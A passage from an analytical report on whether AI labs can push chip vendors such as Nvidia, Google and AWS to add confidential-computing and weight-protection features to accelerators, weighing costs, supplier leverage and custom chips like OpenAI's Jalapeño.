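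These are realistic amounts for a frontier developer. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 5% loss across all of it would cost about $500 million a quarter. Sean reports that the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford that loss, and its willingness to pay depends more on its priorities than on its finances.

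A lab could reduce the cost by using confidential mode only where it serves customers. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If a third of the $10 billion fleet ran in confidential mode, the loss would be about $167 million. This would suit a service that promises to hide customers' data, but it would protect the weights less well, because a thief could still look for them on the research machines.

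Scarcity increases the cost of lost capacity, because a lab that can't buy replacements loses whatever that capacity would have earned. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in that half-year and spent less than $3 billion on computing for customers, so it earned more than $5 for each dollar of that spending. At that rate, losing $500 million of capacity for serving customers would mean more than $2.5 billion in lost sales. This estimate is high because it assumes that customers would have bought all of the missing output and that none would have waited a little longer for an answer.

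As the loss of speed approaches zero, other costs matter more. Engineers have to adapt the customer's software to the mode and approve new measurements after each update. If this work cost $10 million for either customer, it would add 0.1% to the cost of the lab's fleet but double the cost of the bank's cluster. The bank would then want a cloud provider to do the work, while the lab could easily afford to do it alone.

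A faster confidential mode would therefore remove most of the labs' reason to leave it off. It would also make their requests less informative. A lab that insists on the mode despite a 5% slowdown shows how much it values security, but if there were almost no slowdown, any lab could ask for the mode, and the vendor would learn little about whether the lab would pay for the next feature.

### Scarce chips and suppliers that own shares

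A customer's threat to leave is weak if the vendor can sell the same chips to someone else, so Nvidia has little need to change a chip to please one customer. In November 2025, it announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025), and they were still scarce in September 2026. In November 2026, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026). It was keeping about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products.

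Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its revenue for the quarter. If several large customers cut their orders at once, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers. This gives the biggest customers more long-term influence than the shortage suggests, but they could use it only if they were willing to go without chips.

Nvidia's investments in AI labs make the labs less likely to threaten to reject chips that lack tamper protection, because a lab that needs Nvidia for both money and chips would struggle to carry out the threat. Nvidia has committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic and has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the Safe Superintelligence deal is worth several billion dollars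 and will increase the lab's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever called Vera Rubin his company's "big bet".

In *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, an analysis of the results to July 2026, the investor Tunguz counts $101 billion in shares that Nvidia holds in its own customers. Tunguz also notes that Nvidia took 60 days on average to collect payment, up from 45, and interprets the longer wait as help for buyers who need finance. In October, according to 24/7 Wall St., Nvidia invested $3 billion in Meta, which agreed to expand its use of Nvidia's new hardware.

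Nvidia also describes a new model in which it helps neoclouds obtain credit, sells them the equipment and takes a share of their rental income. Among the first partners, Sharon AI is deploying up to 40,000 GPUs and Firmus is building a site for up to 170,000. The arrangement could give the labs some leverage, because if a lab refuses to put its weights in a neocloud without hardware protection, Nvidia loses part of the rent as well as a possible future sale. That may be one reason for Nvidia to promote Confidential Bare Metal, though the company does not make the connection.

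Anthropic depends on its cloud providers in similar ways. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity under their commercial contracts. Zinner explains that Anthropic owes minimum payments even if it uses less capacity. It can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, though it can also drop Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

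Missing security features would breach the contract only if it required them. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it published, including prices and capacity figures, so the agreements could include a confidential security requirement. If they don't, Anthropic gave up much of its leverage when it signed.

The cloud providers also compete with Anthropic, which warns in its S-1 that they might put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from supplying it. This gives Anthropic a reason to want machines whose owners can't see inside them. Asking for such machines could be awkward, though, because Anthropic would be asking competitors to buy hardware that protects Anthropic from them.

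### Several suppliers and direct contracts

The labs have worked to avoid depending on any one supplier. Anthropic told investors that it spent years building software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs across different clouds. Friar wrote that OpenAI preserves "credible choice across providers, hardware, and deployment models", partly to keep prices under control. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, gives it another option.

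PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. The estimate predates the S-1, and Anthropic has since expanded its use of those machines. Either side can use the cancellation clause, so SpaceX could force the move. Even so, $5 billion is less than two months of the rent Anthropic expects to pay there, so the cost of switching is a serious obstacle for a lab of this size but not a prohibitive one.

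Being able to choose between suppliers gives a lab more leverage over price than over security. A lab can press Nvidia on price by taking its work to a cheaper chip. Threatening to move model weights off a Blackwell GPU would persuade Nvidia to add protection only if the other chip were more secure, and Nvidia appears to be ahead of AMD and Google in the confidential computing it offers customers.

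The same choice gives labs leverage over the vendors that are behind. OpenAI could tell AMD that services such as Private Inference will run on Nvidia until Instinct has its own trusted execution environment (TEE), and Anthropic could tell Google or Amazon something similar about its most sensitive models. If those vendors caught up, competition could lead Nvidia to make its own chips more secure, even if no lab could force it to directly.

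It isn't clear that labs use their choice in this way. Friar lists capability, speed, reliability, efficiency and cost as the qualities OpenAI looks for in its mix of systems, and does not mention security. The omission is only weak evidence, because a finance chief writing about economics would concentrate on cost. But it is consistent with OpenAI's large agreement for AMD chips that had no TEE.

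Timing may give the labs more leverage. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what that capacity will earn. This is expensive and risky, but it lets Anthropic negotiate early enough to affect a design. Of the $900.9 billion in its latest filing, Anthropic expects about $449 billion to fall after 2030, when it will mostly rent accelerators that no vendor has yet finished designing. A requirement in those contracts could reach the vendors' planners before the architecture freeze. After signing, Anthropic could still ask for changes, but it would have to pay its minimums whether or not the vendor agreed.

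### The four conditions compared

The table applies the conditions to Nvidia's customers. "AI labs" here means labs that mainly rent their hardware, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It excludes Google and Meta, which buy their own.

| Condition | AI labs | Cloud providers | Regulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large share of sales | Probably met by the largest labs, but mostly through other companies' orders | Met: hyperscale companies alone account for 56% of data-centre sales | Unknown, and divided among many buyers |
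| Alternative supplier | Good for price, poor for security | Strongest at Google and Amazon, which have their own chips | Partly met: they can keep the data off accelerators or run a downloaded model on their own servers |
| Direct channel | Met by the largest labs, through partnerships and some direct purchases | Met | Mostly through cloud providers and server makers |
| Willingness to give up price, volume or speed | Little public evidence before OpenAI's Private Inference | Depends on whether their own customers will pay | Strong if the data cannot otherwise go on a GPU, weak if a contract is enough |

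Cloud providers have the most buying power, but they have mixed reasons to use it to push for secure accelerators. Confidential computing shuts out their own staff and makes their machines harder to manage. They gain from it only if it brings in customers who would otherwise stay away, or protects the providers from blame after a break-in. Microsoft's early work with Nvidia and Google's work for Apple show that a cloud provider will invest in it when it expects such customers.

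Labs and regulated customers can therefore strengthen each other's case without coordinating. A bank that won't move its records without protection gives a cloud provider a reason to offer it, and a lab that fills whole data centres gives the provider enough volume to justify asking the vendor for it. This works best for features that both want, such as encrypted links between GPUs, but labs would have to create most of the demand for protection against a state that can open the chip.

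A lab could accept a later delivery, a higher price or fewer chips in return for more secure accelerators. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly described making such a trade.

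## What developers choose when they design their own chips

A lab that designs its own accelerator can trade speed for security without asking a vendor. It decides how much of the chip's area, power and schedule goes to each, so the chip is better evidence of the lab's priorities than a public request. OpenAI has designed one chip, Google and Amazon have designed several generations, and Anthropic was still assembling a chip team in 2026.

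### What OpenAI has published about Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip runs finished models and does not train new ones. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design, with some help from Broadcom. OpenAI published its security requirements in May 2024, before the design was under way, so timing can't explain a missing feature in Jalapeño as it can in Nvidia's chips. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of OpenAI's talk at a chip-design conference, dates the architectural concept to late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date tape-out to November 2025.

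When OpenAI (2026) unveiled its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom on 24 June, it stressed performance per watt and the nine months from initial design to tape-out, and mentioned no security feature. Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that, on three public models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and answered sooner. At the conference, OpenAI's engineers presented two measures that had guided the design: how long a user waits for a complete answer, and how many tokens the system produces per joule of energy. Neither OpenAI's August results nor ServeTheHome's slide-by-slide report of the talk mentions a root of trust, attestation or memory encryption.

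Jalapeño could still have these features. Talks at such conferences are mostly about performance, and a company that doesn't sell its chip has no buyers who need to know how it is protected. Broadcom also reuses much of its circuitry from one custom chip to the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Jalapeño may therefore have inherited an unannounced secure start-up block.

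OpenAI's AI tools made the chip's matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, 10% smaller. OpenAI writes that such savings let the team "fit more compute performance into the chip". A revised version of the chip was already at the factory in August, and Shan and colleagues report that it gains roughly 25% more performance per watt. In both cases OpenAI reports using the improvement for speed or efficiency. However, a root of trust can be a very small circuit and may have been in the plan from the start.

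Memory encryption would have been harder to include, because Jalapeño reads its memory at 15.4 terabytes per second and the encryption circuits would have to keep up. But OpenAI could have accepted some loss of speed. If protection reduced throughput by 5%, a chip that did 1.5 times as much work per watt as its rival would still do about 1.43 times as much. However, OpenAI is limited more by electricity than by money, as Shan and colleagues explain, so it can't make up the loss just by buying more chips. In the 100-megawatt deployment it is aiming for next, a 5% loss would waste the equivalent of five megawatts.

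OpenAI is working with neoclouds to deploy Jalapeño, so the racks will need some protection from the people who run the data centre. Eight cables along the front of the rack connect each tray of eight chips to a separate tray of AMD processors. If the traffic is unencrypted, a technician could read it by tapping a cable. OpenAI could protect the host side with the trusted execution environment (TEE) in AMD's processors, but it has not said whether it does so or whether Jalapeño encrypts its end of the connection.

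Owning the design of its Jalapeño chip would make it much easier for OpenAI to meet its own 2024 request for weights that only authorized parties' chips can decrypt. OpenAI doesn't plan to sell the chip, so it will have ordered every genuine one. A key fused into each chip at the factory would therefore identify the chip's owner as well as its maker, though OpenAI would still have to cancel the keys of stolen chips.

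### Hiring for secure silicon

OpenAI's job advertisements show more interest in hardware security than its chip announcements do. The first priority listed in its advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* is to help design secure silicon with OpenAI's chip designers, verification engineers and firmware team, and with foundries. The architect joins a team whose work runs "from boot measurements to GPU confidential computation", and aligns partners' hardware with OpenAI's trusted computing requirements. The job pays between $293,000 and $490,000 a year, plus shares.

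OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* role covers the servers around the chip. The engineer builds systems to check bare-metal machines before they are allowed to run any work, and tests whether delivered hardware and firmware match what the vendor promised. The engineer also works with OpenAI's confidential-computing projects, some of them on "novel hardware platforms". Jalapeño would fit that description, but OpenAI doesn't name it.

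These advertisements are good evidence that OpenAI wants security experts involved in designing its chips. They are weaker evidence about Jalapeño, because neither gives a date. An architect who arrived after the code was locked in 2025 could have influenced the firmware and the next generation, but would have had little influence on the first generation's circuits.

Richard Ho's position is similar. In September 2025 he said of safety that "It has to be built into the hardware", according to TechRadar, and his own chip, Jalapeño, taped out two months later. Ho and two others presented it at the conference in August 2026, and ServeTheHome's account mentions no kill switch, secure enclave or sensor for abnormal behaviour. The revised chip has better tracing, which records what the hardware is doing. This is the closest feature OpenAI has disclosed to the constant monitoring Ho wanted, but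 Shan and colleagues describe it as a tool for measuring performance.

### Google's TPUs

Google has documented much more about the security of its TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains how Google's consumer privacy service keeps users' data from the company's staff. The service's ordinary processors use AMD's TEE. The TPUs run on what Google calls a hardened platform, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Only attested programs can run there, administrators can't open a command line, and data can leave only where a rule allows it.

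Most of this protection appears to be outside the accelerator. The root of trust is Titan, which Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes as a low-power microcontroller that Google also puts in servers and network equipment. Titan measures the machine's firmware and holds keys installed at the factory. Google says it extended its security architecture to the TPU hardware itself, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium, but does not specify which circuits changed.

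Vendors seldom explain such changes, but Google says it made the extension "to meet Private AI Compute's needs", so the need came from a consumer service. Google's lab, Google DeepMind, helped produce the document, but the stated purpose is to protect users' data, not model weights.

A month before Google published this, its representative said at elsiejang1's workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Both statements can be true, because Google had protected TPUs for a service it runs itself, where its own systems check the attestations, but did not yet offer outside customers a TPU that they could check.

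Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that users get strong protection against a rogue administrator but not against Google as a whole. For example, Google could have its central control system authorize an altered server that copies users' data. The reviewers consider some such power unavoidable because whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract the data.

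That limit matters for any lab that wants to use its own chip to hide customers' data from itself. If OpenAI ran Private Inference on Jalapeño, it would have designed the chip used to verify its own promise not to read prompts. With an Nvidia GPU, another company provides the signature. A lab's own chip is therefore well suited to protecting the lab's weights from a host, but an outside vendor's chip is more convincing to a customer who distrusts the lab. Outside audits would help, as would a second root of trust from an independent company, which Apple requires for sensitive components.

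Google used Nvidia's chips rather than its own TPUs for Apple's service. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla do not mention TPUs or explain the choice. Apple may have wanted outsiders to be able to check everything, and in November 2025 Google was still planning to let experts inspect the attestation of its own service.

In 2026 Google announced a confidential TPU for customers, the TPU 8tx. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as "optimized for secure and confidential inference" and intended for regulated businesses and governments that run frontier or proprietary models alongside sensitive data. The 8tx was not yet on sale, and Google had not explained which protections are in the chip. It is a separate system from the two main chips of its generation, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Google designed those two with Google DeepMind, according to Quartz (2026). *Inside the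 eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), written by two Google managers, lists the three pillars of TPU design as scalability, reliability and efficiency.

Google has a frontier lab that can ask for any chip feature it wants, yet it promotes its main chips for their scale and efficiency and its confidential system as a product for regulated customers. This supports the view that regulated customers drive the security features. However, Google may not need a TEE in the TPU to protect Gemini in its own data centres, where it controls the building, the staff and the software. It has more need of one when the weights or the data belong to somebody else.

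### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon Web Services (AWS) secures its Trainium machines at the server level with its Nitro System, which combines dedicated chips with a small hypervisor. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the Nitro Controller as the root of trust for the whole machine, responsible for the other components' firmware. The accelerator therefore relies on a separate chip to verify that its firmware is genuine.

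AWS was advertising its Nitro System as protection for model weights before OpenAI made its request. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* (2024) reports that in April 2024 AWS called the security of weights "paramount". Nitro dates from 2017, so Amazon was applying an existing system to a new concern. AWS states that its operators have no way to access the data customers send to an accelerator.

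For some time, customers had to take that on trust or rely on a 2023 review by NCC Group. In 2025 AWS introduced attestation for whole rented machines, including those with GPUs and AI accelerators, as *AWS re:Invent 2025* describes. A security module on the server signs the measurements, so a lab can check its own software and drivers before its weights arrive. The Trainium chip does not sign them with a key of its own. In 2026 AWS added a component whose isolation of virtual machines it has proved mathematically (AWS, 2026). This further strengthens the server's security but does not change the accelerator.

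Amazon, like Google, rents out the machine and also made the hardware used to verify it. Anthropic can use Nitro to keep individual Amazon employees from accessing Claude's weights, but not to rule out a decision by Amazon, which is also a competitor, to access them.

Anthropic would have had the best opportunity to ask for more security, because it works with Amazon's chip designers. But the published examples of that work concern performance, and AWS describes Trainium as having "one goal: the best economics for AI workloads at scale". No comparable information is public about Anthropic's part in the design of TPUs.

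Anthropic tries to influence vendors' security. Its job posting *Systems Integrity Security Architect* includes working with hardware vendors "to ensure security capabilities meet our requirements" and building attestation from the root of trust up to the application. The architect must also add security controls "without impacting training performance". Taken literally, that rules out even the small slowdown that confidential computing usually causes, at least for training.

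### Anthropic's own chip

On 5 August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was building a team to design chips for Claude. It said it wanted its models to run faster and more efficiently, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers*. Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Anthropic had already begun early work and held talks with Samsung about manufacturing. Anthropic has not announced a finished design or a production date.

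Anthropic's (2026) advertisement for silicon engineers lists eight kinds of expertise, from front-end design to packaging, but not security. The omission may only reflect how chip teams divide their work, because security circuits also need front-end designers and verification engineers. The new engineers will decide what to build, buy or license, so Anthropic could license a root of trust from a specialist. The team had 15 people by November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026), and such a small team has good reason to buy whatever it can.

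Anthropic can build the requirements from its 2025 paper into this chip from the start. If it worked at OpenAI's pace from August 2026, it would reach tape-out around the end of 2027 and begin deployment in early 2029, or somewhat sooner if the early work was well advanced.

### How a custom chip can press an outside vendor

A lab with its own chip can threaten to buy fewer from other vendors. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* predicts that the chip will give OpenAI negotiating leverage with Nvidia even though it does not replace Nvidia's products. Like any rival chip, Jalapeño would provide leverage over security only if it were more secure than Nvidia's chips. A chip that is only faster per watt puts pressure on Nvidia to improve speed and price, and may make Nvidia less inclined to devote chip area to anything else.

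The threat is weaker because Jalapeño can't train models, most of its production isn't due until late 2027, and OpenAI wants every chip it can get. Ho told Axios (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*) that Nvidia and AMD both remain part of OpenAI's supply. OpenAI also keeps the chip to itself, so a bank can't use it as an alternative to Nvidia.

Designing a chip also teaches a lab how much area and power security features take. If Nvidia tells OpenAI that encrypting GPU memory would take too much of either, OpenAI's engineers can compare that claim with estimates for their own design. Broadcom could also spread the knowledge, since it builds chips for several customers and reuses its circuits. If OpenAI paid for a good security block, later customers might get it more cheaply, unless the contract gave OpenAI exclusive rights.

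New vendors may respond sooner than Nvidia because they can't yet choose their customers. One accelerator start-up says in its job listing *Principal Platform Security Architect* that "Hyperscale customers will not deploy an accelerator they cannot verify". The architect will provide the root of trust, attestation and signed firmware updates. Hyperscale customers are the largest cloud and internet companies, so this is evidence of their influence more than the labs'.

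### What nine months to tape-out would change

OpenAI took nine months to go from the first code describing the circuits to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome. Tape-out was in November 2025, so coding began in about February 2025, some 22 months before the first deployments OpenAI planned for the end of 2026. A fast conventional schedule takes about 30 to 36 months from the start of design to availability, so a security requirement that was ready when coding began could reach deployed chips 8 to 14 months sooner than on that schedule.

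That comparison makes the custom chip's development look faster than it was, because it leaves out the hiring and planning that came before the code. Counting from the start of the project in mid-2024, OpenAI needed about two and a half years, at least as long as a fast vendor needs. Later generations should save more time, because the team and its tools will already exist.

The shorter schedule also lets developers add requirements later in the design process. OpenAI's engineers said at the conference that they made major changes up to the day they locked the code, so someone could still have argued for a security feature in early 2025. But engineers must test security circuits with particular care, because an update can't fix a mistake in the chip's read-only start-up code. A team hurrying to reach tape-out may prefer to leave such a feature for the next chip.

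None of this helps unless the developer makes security a requirement. OpenAI's second generation was "deep in development" by August 2026, and its third was taking shape. At the conference, OpenAI said its goal was better performance per watt for the second and cheap, fast responses for the third. If Private Inference, which OpenAI introduced that September, creates a need for new security circuits, they are more likely to appear in the third generation. A design whose coding began in early 2027 could reach its first data centres in late 2028 at Jalapeño's pace, but a faster schedule does not ensure that the chip will include those circuits.
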